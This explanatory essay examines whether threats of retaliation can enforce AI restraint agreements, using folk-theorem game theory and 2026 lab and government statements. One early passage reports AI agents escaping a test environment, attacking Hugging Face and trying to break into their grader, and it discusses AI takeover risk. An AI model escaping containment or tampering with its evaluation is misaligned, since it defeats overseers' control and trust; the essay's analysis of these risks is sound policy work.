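# Decisive strategic advantage and the limits of retaliation as a way to enforce AI restraint

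## What an AI restraint agreement is, and what breaking it could win

A restraint agreement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a formal or tacit deal in which AI developers or states limit how capable their systems become or how quickly those systems improve. Calls for such deals multiplied in 2026, as the leading companies handed more of their own research to AI. Courts and regulators can hold companies in one country to a deal, but rival states have no such authority above them and usually rely on the threat of retaliation, so that each side holds back because the other will resume racing if it cheats. Game theorists have shown, in results known as the folk theorem, that such threats can sustain cooperation among patient players who meet repeatedly. But the threat works only if the players will meet again. If one party could use AI to improve AI, pull far ahead in a single push and dominate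 everyone else permanently, the others would have no later chance to punish it. The strength of this objection depends on how long such a lead would last, how quickly the others would notice the cheating, and how sure of winning the cheater could be.

### Why stop partway

Most of the AI executives and researchers who called for restraint in 2026 wanted to hold or slow development, rather than stop it, at a stage where AI systems are capable enough to teach researchers something about alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, explains why he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people were already proposing one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, so researchers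 given an extra year would have had little to study, which he likens to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. He calls this "pacing", which means developing AI no faster than safety work advances, as opposed to racing, which means developing it at full speed.

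The argument depends on a middle stage that may be short if the abilities that make a model useful to alignment researchers are largely the ones that make it dangerous. Nobody has measured where that stage begins or ends, and the figure of 6 to 12 months is one man's estimate. Restricting what developers do with a model, rather than how strong it is, reduces the problem somewhat. For example, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a rule Anthropic adopted in November that lets safety and security staff use a new model immediately but makes research on stronger models wait.

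However long the middle stage lasts, a hold works only if every developer able to go beyond it stays within it, because the danger comes from the strongest system anywhere. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, when it called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the American laboratories from one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If one developer stopped alone for a year, its American rivals would probably pass it, and then perhaps the Chinese ones, and the dangerous systems would arrive at about the same date as before.

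Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. The description fits only if a lab gains by racing both when the other side races and when it holds back. A developer who expects uncontrolled AI to ruin the winner as well as the losers may rank the outcomes differently.

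### The prize for cheating

In most industries, a firm that breaks a deal to hold back a product gains a head start, and then the others catch up. AI may differ because progress may speed itself up through automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic said in June that it had not reached that point, but its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a loose proxy for research progress, but the evaluation group METR has since found that AI help was also making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast.

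A breakout is the breaking of a restraint agreement, openly or in secret, in order to use automated AI research to build far stronger AI. It differs from ordinary cheating because the cheater's lead might keep growing. Stronger AI does research faster, which produces still stronger AI, so a three-month head start that would shrink in another industry might grow in this one.

The most that a breakout could win is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world ...", where "it" is the leading project. The definition covers what the leader could do and leaves open what it would choose to do. A somewhat smaller lead would also make threats of retaliation ineffective, provided it let the leader dominate all its rivals and left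 them unable to resist effectively. The rivals could then no longer carry out the punishment that was supposed to deter the breach, whether or not the leader went on to rule the world.

An ordinary lead in AI, even a long one, falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage. A company with the best model for a year takes customers from its competitors, but they can still hire its staff, copy its methods, buy more chips and overtake it. A state would have a decisive advantage if its AI could shut down another state's computer networks and weaken its military response before that state understood what was happening. Whether automated AI research could give anyone such an advantage is disputed.

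Amodei's view of a deal with China depends on how much a country could gain by breaking it. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to his plan, paraphrases the September essay as saying that an international agreement would have to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a country that secretly broke it could dramatically tilt the world's balance of power. Tilting the balance falls short of a decisive strategic advantage, so he is not quite claiming that a cheat would gain one. But his reasoning has the same form, in that the more a country could gain from a breach, the less the parties can rely on trust or on responding afterwards.

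### Companies have governments above them, states have nobody

The parties to a restraint agreement may be companies or states, and the difference matters because a government can enforce restraint on companies. It can require them to submit their models for testing, forbid a release, fine a firm that lies to inspectors and, ultimately, send in the police. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for roughly this kind of legislation. By Parekh's account, it would let the government or licensed testers block a company's internal training as well as its releases. Under such a law, a company considering a breakout would face an authority stronger than itself, and its rivals would not need to threaten it.

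American law may currently be as much an obstacle as a help. Amodei said in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He did not elaborate in his summary of the plan, but the obvious difficulty is competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals to hold back what they sell.

No court can compel the United States or China to comply with an AI restraint treaty. The treaty can provide for inspectors and a forum for complaints, but any penalty has to come from the other parties. An American company and a Chinese company have the same problem, because each is subject to its own government and no government has authority over both. Even two American companies are in much the same situation as long as the US government declines to act. Each can do little more than watch the other and respond to what it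 sees.

### What had anyone promised by December 2026?

A good deal of advocacy for restraint in 2026 came from inside the laboratories. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,300 by September. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate industry-wide slowdown. They did not commit to slowing down themselves.

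Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, replied within hours, and *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him as saying "we will do the same." Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed, but *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to the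 evaluators. The commitment is real and would make a later agreement easier to check, but it doesn't limit capability, so a company could admit evaluators and continue racing.

Others rejected a coordinated slowdown outright. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who opposed it, had argued in August that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke against slowing down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump did the same two days after Amodei's essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. His refusal matters more than the other two because Amodei's second step needs government support and the third needs the government to negotiate.

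*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks in the summer after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The pauses show that a leading company can survive stopping for two weeks, but they are poor evidence about agreements, because OpenAI stopped after its own accident and did not make the pause depend on what any competitor did.

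Amodei's November essay shows most clearly what a company will do alone and what it will do only if others do the same. He proposed that the law impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build even stronger ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a waiting period of 14 days. It also delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them.

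Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost worthless, because even if we are six model generations from the point of no return, the waits would add up to only 84 days. His main objection is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and the others will do the same. The objection may be morally fair, but Amodei's condition is what one would expect from a company in Anthropic's position. A 90-day wait for each of three successive models could delay its capability research by up to nine months, and by Amodei's own estimate its lead over the nearest American rival is seldom more than a few months. Fourteen days is about the longest wait Anthropic can adopt on its own, and a longer one would require a law or an agreement.

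His conditions for a full pause are stricter still. The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to think that safe AI was impossible. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause at the frontier only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

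Washington and Beijing have not come near such a freeze. When Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An incident channel may well prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, and regular talks could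 one day help negotiators. But neither government has accepted any limit on how capable its AI may become or how fast, so there is not yet an agreement that a breakout would violate.

Suppose both sides accepted a restraint agreement, and each believed that a successful breakout might put it permanently beyond the other's reach. No court could enforce the agreement. What would make each side better off keeping it than breaking it?

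## How the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation: the folk theorem and its conditions

The threat of retaliation can sustain a restraint agreement if the losses that follow cheating outweigh the gain from cheating once. The following example illustrates this comparison with invented numbers.

### One round ends in racing

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide once a year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, because both have useful AI and time to make it safe. If one races alone, it gets 5 from its lead and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and both run more risk, so each gets 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

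| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the payoffs T, the temptation to cheat (5); R, the reward for mutual restraint (3); P, the punishment for mutual racing (1); and S, the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the two sides meet only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Promising beforehand to hold back doesn't change this, since each side would still do better by breaking the promise.

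The folk theorem is about rivals who would both prefer restraint but cannot trust each other to keep to it. In other rivalries, at least one side prefers mutual conflict to mutual cooperation, a situation that Oye (1985) calls Deadlock in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states cooperate with no government above them. No deal can then benefit both sides, so there is no cooperation for the threat of retaliation to sustain. A government that expected to win an AI race, and valued winning above safety, might be in that position.

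### What the future adds

Now suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each can see what the other did the year before. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year counts relative to this one. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.8 today if it comes next year and 0.64 if it comes the year after. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the game continues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the mathematics is nearly the same on either reading. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this one, and sees an 80 percent chance that the rivalry will still exist by then, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

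The simplest way to threaten a cheat is a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, which means holding back until the other side races even once, and racing forever after. If B follows it, A can either keep to the agreement permanently or cheat now and face racing in every later year. The two courses are worth:

Keeping to the agreement: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

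Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, A gains an extra 2 this year by cheating and loses 2 in every year after that. At δ = 0.8, the agreement is worth 15 to A and cheating is worth 9. At δ = 0.4, the agreement is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so A cheats. A harsher strategy would not help, because A can always secure 1 a year by racing, and grim trigger already holds it to that. So if grim trigger cannot keep both sides restrained every year, no other strategy in this game can.

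### What the folk theorem establishes

Grim trigger supports one outcome, permanent mutual restraint, while the folk theorem covers a range of outcomes. The theorem got its name because game theorists widely knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Under the classical version, patient players who meet indefinitely can sustain any average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational.

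Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some mixture of the outcomes in the table. For example, if both sides hold back in even years and only A races in odd years, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. That minimum is 1 in the example, so these averages qualify. If both sides are patient enough, B will accept A racing alone every second year, because an average of 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get if both sides raced.

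The classical version may rely on threats that nobody would want to carry out. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proposed a simple solution: after any breach, the players return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the example means that both race. Since racing is each side's best reply to racing, neither has a reason to abandon the punishment. This method can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium does, provided the players discount the future little enough. The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each side's plan remains its best course at every point the game could reach, including after someone has cheated.

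*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, including payoffs that Friedman's threat cannot sustain. This extension matters in games where players can hold each other to payoffs below those of the one-round equilibrium. In the AI example, the lowest payoff a player can be held to and the one-round equilibrium payoff are both 1, so Friedman's result is enough.

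Fudenberg and Maskin needed an extra condition for games with three or more players. Roughly, the players' payoffs must be able to vary independently, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. The general result fails in their example of a three-player game where everyone always receives the same payoff, because nobody can hurt a cheat without suffering equally. A restraint agreement among several AI developers could avoid this problem by using Friedman's threat that everyone will return to racing if anyone cheats. That threat works for any number of players, but one company's breach would end the deal for all of them.

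### Possible, but not assured

None of these theorems predicts that patient rivals will cooperate. Both sides racing every year is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, since a side that expects the other to race forever can do no better than race itself. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998), a synthesis of the many versions, describes the set of possible outcomes as typically "essentially unrestricted". Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, and a formal agreement may help by settling those expectations even though no court enforces it.

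The same numbers determine how much trust the parties need. Suppose A thinks B will either follow grim trigger or race every year regardless, and A must choose between the same two strategies. When δ is 0.8, A gains 6 by holding back if B follows grim trigger and loses 1 if B races regardless. Holding back is therefore the better bet if A thinks the chance that B will reciprocate is more than one in seven. At δ = 0.6 the threshold rises to one in two, and just above 0.5 A must be almost certain, so a little suspicion is enough to break an agreement between barely patient rivals even though the agreement is an equilibrium.

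Laboratory experiments are consistent with this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied how people's play in repeated prisoner's dilemmas changed with experience. Cooperation declined when it could not be an equilibrium, but it did not always grow when it could. In the published version, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation arises with experience only if it is a possible equilibrium, and they quote Fudenberg and Maskin's own later complaint that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many such experiments and again found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium could support it. The subjects were not governments, so the experiments are better evidence about the logic of the game than about how the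 US or Chinese government would act.

### A last round that everyone sees coming

Suppose A and B know their rivalry will last exactly ten years. In the tenth year, neither can be punished later for racing, so both race. In the ninth, both know they will race in the tenth whatever they do now, so holding back gains them nothing and they race then too. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier year. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, racing throughout is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are.

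States seldom know which round will be the last, so they make each decision knowing they may deal with each other again. Oye thinks the objection has limited importance in international relations for this reason. An expiry date in an AI treaty would therefore do less harm than the objection might suggest, as long as both parties expected the rivalry to outlast the treaty and could still retaliate after it ended.

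Cooperation is sometimes possible even when both sides know when the game will end. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem for such games, which applies when the one-round game has several equilibria and each player prefers some of them to others. Suppose that A and B could also break off all relations. If both do so, each gets −2. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The best reply to breaking off is then to break off too, just as the best reply to racing is to race, so both outcomes are equilibria of the one-round game, and breaking off is the worse one for both sides. Now suppose the game lasts two years and both sides plan to hold back in the first. In the second, they plan to race if neither has cheated and to break off relations if either has. A side that cheats in the first year gains 2 that year but loses 3 in the second, when it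 gets −2 instead of 1. A side that cares nearly as much about the second year as the first will therefore hold back in the first.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later established exactly when such a result holds. At least one player, but not every player, must have two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game at the outset. Threats against that player can then help to build threats against the others. The plain prisoner's dilemma fails even this weaker test because it has only one equilibrium. The exception applies to AI rivals only if they have a fallback worse than racing and each would carry it out in the final round.

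Real people also cooperate more than backward induction predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. One explanation, from Kreps and colleagues in 1982, is that a player who sees even a small chance that the other will reciprocate cooperation may find it worthwhile to cooperate until near the end. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that continued at random with games of fixed length and found that the possibility of further rounds still significantly reduced opportunism.

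### Stakes that change from year to year

Political scientists adopted the idea in the 1980s. They used the "shadow of the future", their term for the influence of expected future dealings, to explain how states keep agreements that nobody enforces. Oye lists conditions for this explanation to hold. States must expect to keep dealing with each other, which he thinks they nearly always do, with global nuclear war as a possible exception. The payoffs must also stay roughly the same from one round to the next, which he considers quite restrictive. Military budgeting between two governments meets this condition, because an increase this year leaves them with much the same choices next year. The condition fails when a government is considering a surprise attack and attackers have the advantage, because the attack would change what both sides can do afterwards. Ordinary AI racing is more like military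 budgeting, but a breakout could be more like a surprise attack, and in the extreme case there would be no later round.

Less drastic changes can break an agreement too. Suppose the temptation to cheat, T, grows as AI improves while the other payoffs stay the same. The critical discount factor rises from 0.5 at T = 5 to 0.75 at T = 9 and 0.9 at T = 21. Rivals with a δ of 0.8 can sustain restraint until T passes 11. If both can foresee the year when this will happen, and expect only racing from then on, they have a known last round and backward induction applies.

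Cooperation can also break down in a game with no last round if the players value the future less and less. Benoît and Krishna (1998) give an example in which the discount factor δ starts near 1 and falls gradually towards 0.5. The payoffs are R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3. With T = 5, the critical value of δ is 0.6. The players know that δ will eventually fall below this and that they will then stop cooperating, so by backward induction they don't cooperate in earlier rounds either. With T = 4, the critical value is exactly 0.5, δ always remains a little above it, and cooperation can survive. If AI developers expected each year to matter less than the last, because the contest would probably be over soon, a small difference in the payoffs could decide whether their agreement held.

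### Patience and the length of a round

A government's δ depends partly on its politics. Oye observes that leaders in their final term probably discount the future more than leaders who are running for re-election. δ also depends on how quickly the parties can respond to each other. A government with a yearly δ of 0.8 has a quarterly δ of about 0.95, so it would have less to gain by cheating if its rival could react every three months rather than once a year. Oye credits Thomas Schelling and Robert Axelrod with the related idea of dividing a large exchange into many small ones. For AI, this would favor a series of modest limits with frequent checks over a single large concession, because neither side would gain much by cheating at any one step.

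The parties can also change the payoffs. In Oye's account, a superpower that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones reduces both its own gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one. If a comparable measure in AI lowered T from 5 to 4, the critical discount factor would fall from one half to one third.

### Breaches that the other side can see

Grim trigger assumes that B always notices when A races. Suppose instead that B notices with probability q, and never discovers a breach it misses in the first year. A still gains 2 by cheating once. At δ = 0.8, A would lose 8 from the full punishment, so q must be at least 1/4 to deter cheating. At δ = 0.6, A would lose only 3, so q must be at least 2/3. Patience can therefore make up for poor monitoring to some extent. Slow discovery also weakens deterrence, because the cheater gains for several years before the punishment starts.

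The parties must also agree on what counts as a violation. Oye's example is détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the same statement of principles but had very different ideas of what would violate it. An AI agreement that limited only chips could run into the same trouble if, say, one side's researchers found a way to get much stronger models from the same number of chips. False alarms can also end an agreement. If B had a one-in-ten chance each year of wrongly concluding that A had cheated, a grim-trigger agreement would last ten years on average, even if neither side ever cheated.

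### Punishment that somebody will carry out, and that hurts

In this example, punishment need not be permanent to deter cheating. At δ = 0.8, one year of racing reduces a cheater's payoff by 1.6, which is less than the 2 it gained, but two years reduce it by 2.88. An agreement could therefore provide for two years of racing after a breach, followed by a return to restraint, so that a false alarm would no longer end the agreement.

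Even so, the injured party may prefer to forgive. Once A has cheated, both would do better to go straight back to 3 a year than to spend two years at 1, and if A foresees that B will agree to this, the threat no longer deters A. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies this weakness in games that end, and the same temptation exists in games that do not. One remedy is a punishment that benefits the punisher. For example, A might have to hold back for a year while B races, so that B gets 5 and has no reason to skip the punishment. At δ = 0.8 this would deter A from cheating, and A would accept the penalty if refusing only postponed it. In an AI race, this would mean the cheater holding back while its rival caught up.

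Some threats fail because carrying them out hurts the punisher too much. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which a player loses 2 in every round it punishes the other, while the cheater is held to 0. The punisher will do this only if it faces a longer punishment for refusing, and the other player then needs the same kind of threat to carry out that one. Each punishment has to be longer than the last, and no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain them all. Their solution for two players is a fixed period in which each side holds the other to its floor, after which both return to the agreement. If either side eases off early, the period starts again.

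Resuming an AI race poses no such problem in the example, since B gets 1 by racing when its rival races and 0 by holding back. But B must still be able to race. Oye points out that governments often struggle to change course in response to a rival, because domestic interests resist it and it is easier to win support for a fixed policy than a conditional one. An AI developer that had let its research staff leave or its computing contracts lapse during years of restraint could not retaliate quickly.

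Retaliation also has to leave the cheater worse off than restraint would, and the critical discount factor rises with P. If A's lead from cheating partly protected it, so that it got 2 a year while B raced against it, the critical value would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. With P at 2.5, it would be 0.8. With P at 3, A would do as well under retaliation as under the agreement, and the critical value would be 1. Beyond that, no amount of patience would keep A to the deal.

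## The case that retaliation cannot deter a decisive breakout

Several writers have argued that a threat to resume racing cannot enforce an AI restraint agreement if a breakout might give the cheater a decisive strategic advantage, because a cheater with that advantage would have nothing to fear from retaliation.

### Punishing a violator that has already won

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong were among the first to apply this reasoning to AI. In an extended abstract from around 2011, they discuss an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that might follow once AI systems can design better AI systems. They write that other states can punish a breach of a nuclear arms control agreement after the fact, but that a state that went through an intelligence explosion in secret might be able to withstand any later sanctions. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013)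 cites a 2009 paper of theirs and simply asserts that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world.

Shulman and Armstrong's argument depends on the speed of progress, not on any particular weapon. A state that falls slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if AI made research run many times faster in one country, a rival a few months behind could be many generations behind in military technology. They think a lead of many generations is much more likely than a lead of one to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Gaps of months or years between rivals are normal. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed spies inside the American program to test its bomb by 1949.

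They do not rule out agreements. They think states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an accident or a rival's dominance would threaten every state. They also think early AI systems might make compliance easier to check.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was less hopeful in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his series *Situational Awareness*, he calls the idea of an international safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" is too easy. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realize that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. Each would be tempted to race ahead and would expect the others to be tempted too.

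Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his model of a decisive lead. The American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest humans) could be equally decisive, and that months might be enough if progress is very fast. He expects such a lead to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, because the leader could find the other side's submarines, disable its weapons with swarms of tiny drones and intercept any remaining missiles.

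Aschenbrenner accepts that some arms control is stable. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially in the 1980s but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have escaped destruction by secretly building more. He thinks agreements become unstable when they reduce weapons to very low levels or when technology is changing quickly, because a crash program can then overwhelm everyone else. By this standard, the restraint that AI executives called for in 2026 looks fragile, because a developer whose AI can already do useful research would be close to a breakout.

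Hunter Ash, in a 2026 tweet quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws a different contrast with nuclear weapons. A state can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but those who fear superintelligence think building it and "firing" it are the same act. A government that waits for proof that its rival has cheated would therefore start building its own too late. Ash makes an exception if the chance of AI destroying everyone is well above 50 percent, but the post argues that a much smaller shared danger may be enough.

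### How likely does success have to be?

These writers give no probability that a breakout would succeed, but their argument does not require certainty. Extending the example of rivals A and B shows how likely success must be for the argument to hold. Suppose A's breakout proves decisive with probability p. If it does, A gets W = 10 in every later year and B gets 0. If it fails, both sides race and A gets P = 1 a year, as under grim trigger. In the year of the breakout, A gets T = 5 either way.

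The comparison is easier with yearly averages, which come from multiplying each total by 1 − δ. Restraint averages R = 3, so A keeps the agreement only if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[pW + (1 − p)P].

At δ = 0.8, the agreement is worth 15 to A in total, a failed breakout 9 and a successful one 45. A breaks even when p, the chance that a breakout succeeds, is one in six. If p is any higher, A cheats, even though B threatens to race forever.

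In the ordinary repeated game, enough patience would solve this problem. Here it does not. As δ approaches 1, the single year in which A gets T stops mattering, and the condition becomes p ≤ p*, where the threshold probability is

p* = (R − P)/(W − P) = (3 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 2/9.

A will break out if it thinks the chance of success, p, is above about 22 percent, however much it cares about the future. This threshold is what A gains from restraint over racing, 2 a year, divided by what it gains from dominance over racing, 9 a year. Both gains last forever, so a player that gives the future more weight gives more weight to both. Above the threshold, a more patient A expects to gain more by breaking out. If p is 0.3, its total expected gain is 4.8 at δ = 0.8 and 8.3 at δ = 0.9.

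The figure of 5 for the year of the breakout may be too high, since a developer working in secret could not sell its stronger models or use them openly. If A got only its usual 3 that year, the threshold would be 2/9 at every value of δ, so patience would make no difference.

The threshold is much more sensitive to W, which nobody can measure. If dominance were worth 21 a year instead of 5, p* would fall from one half to one tenth. The p in the formula is also A's own estimate, so a government that overrates its chances enough will break out even if it is bound to fail.

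### Breaking out for fear that the rival will

A might also cheat because it expects B to. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Standard investment theory predicts that people delay decisions when uncertainty is extreme. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race as a contest of pre-emption to explain why the US and China are instead speeding up, despite acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

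The fear can be added to the example. Suppose that in each year of restraint there is a chance h that B breaks out decisively, which leaves A with 0 from then on. If V is the average value of restraint to A, then V = (1 − δ)R + δ(1 − h)V, because A gets 3 this year and the agreement survives into the next with probability 1 − h. Solving for V gives

V = (1 − δ)R/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

If B has a 2 percent chance of breaking out each year (h = 0.02), restraint is worth 2.54 to A at δ = 0.9 but only 1.01 at δ = 0.99. Cheating at δ = 0.99 averages 1.04 even if A has no chance of winning. A very patient A would therefore rather race forever than accept that yearly risk, because B would almost certainly break out eventually.

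| δ | Highest p at which A keeps the agreement if B never breaks out | Highest p if B has a 2% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 22% | None (A cheats even at p = 0) |

This calculation assumes, as a large simplification, that racing is always worth 1 a year, which means that A removes the danger of B's breakout by returning to the race. That is plausible to the extent that a developer moving at full speed is hard to leave behind. But if the 2 percent danger continued during the race, cheating at δ = 0.99 with no chance of winning would average only 0.38, and A would keep the agreement. If racing instead gave each side a 2 percent chance a year of winning decisively, it would average about 4.2 at the same δ, and both would prefer the race to the agreement from the start. Fear of the rival is therefore a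 reason to cheat only if racing offers some protection or some chance of winning.

### Why patience stops helping

The ordinary folk theorem assumes that players face the same choices and payoffs in every round. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the situation (or "state") can change between rounds, partly because of what the players do. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the theorem to a wide range of these games.

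Renault and Ziliotto set out the conditions that Dutta needed in *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games*. The starting state must not affect the payoffs that players can reach in the long run, or the lowest long-run payoff that the others can force on a player. The set of reachable payoffs must also have full dimension, which for two players means that it covers an area and not just a line. Yamamoto (2018), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, explains that independence from the starting state is useful because it lets players reward or punish one another flexibly through future payoffs.

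The three states in the AI example are a balance between the rivals, dominance by A and dominance by B. While the balance lasts, B can hold A's payoff to 1 a year by racing. Once A dominates, A gets 10 a year whatever B does. Both kinds of dominance are absorbing states, meaning the game never leaves them. Renault and Ziliotto point out that Dutta's conditions exclude games with several absorbing states that have different payoffs.

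Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, proved a related result for games in which no single player can permanently stop the others from changing the state. The others can then ensure that the present state has little effect on the distant future. For AI, this would mean that B could always bring A back into a real contest, even if it took decades. A lasting decisive strategic advantage would let A prevent that.

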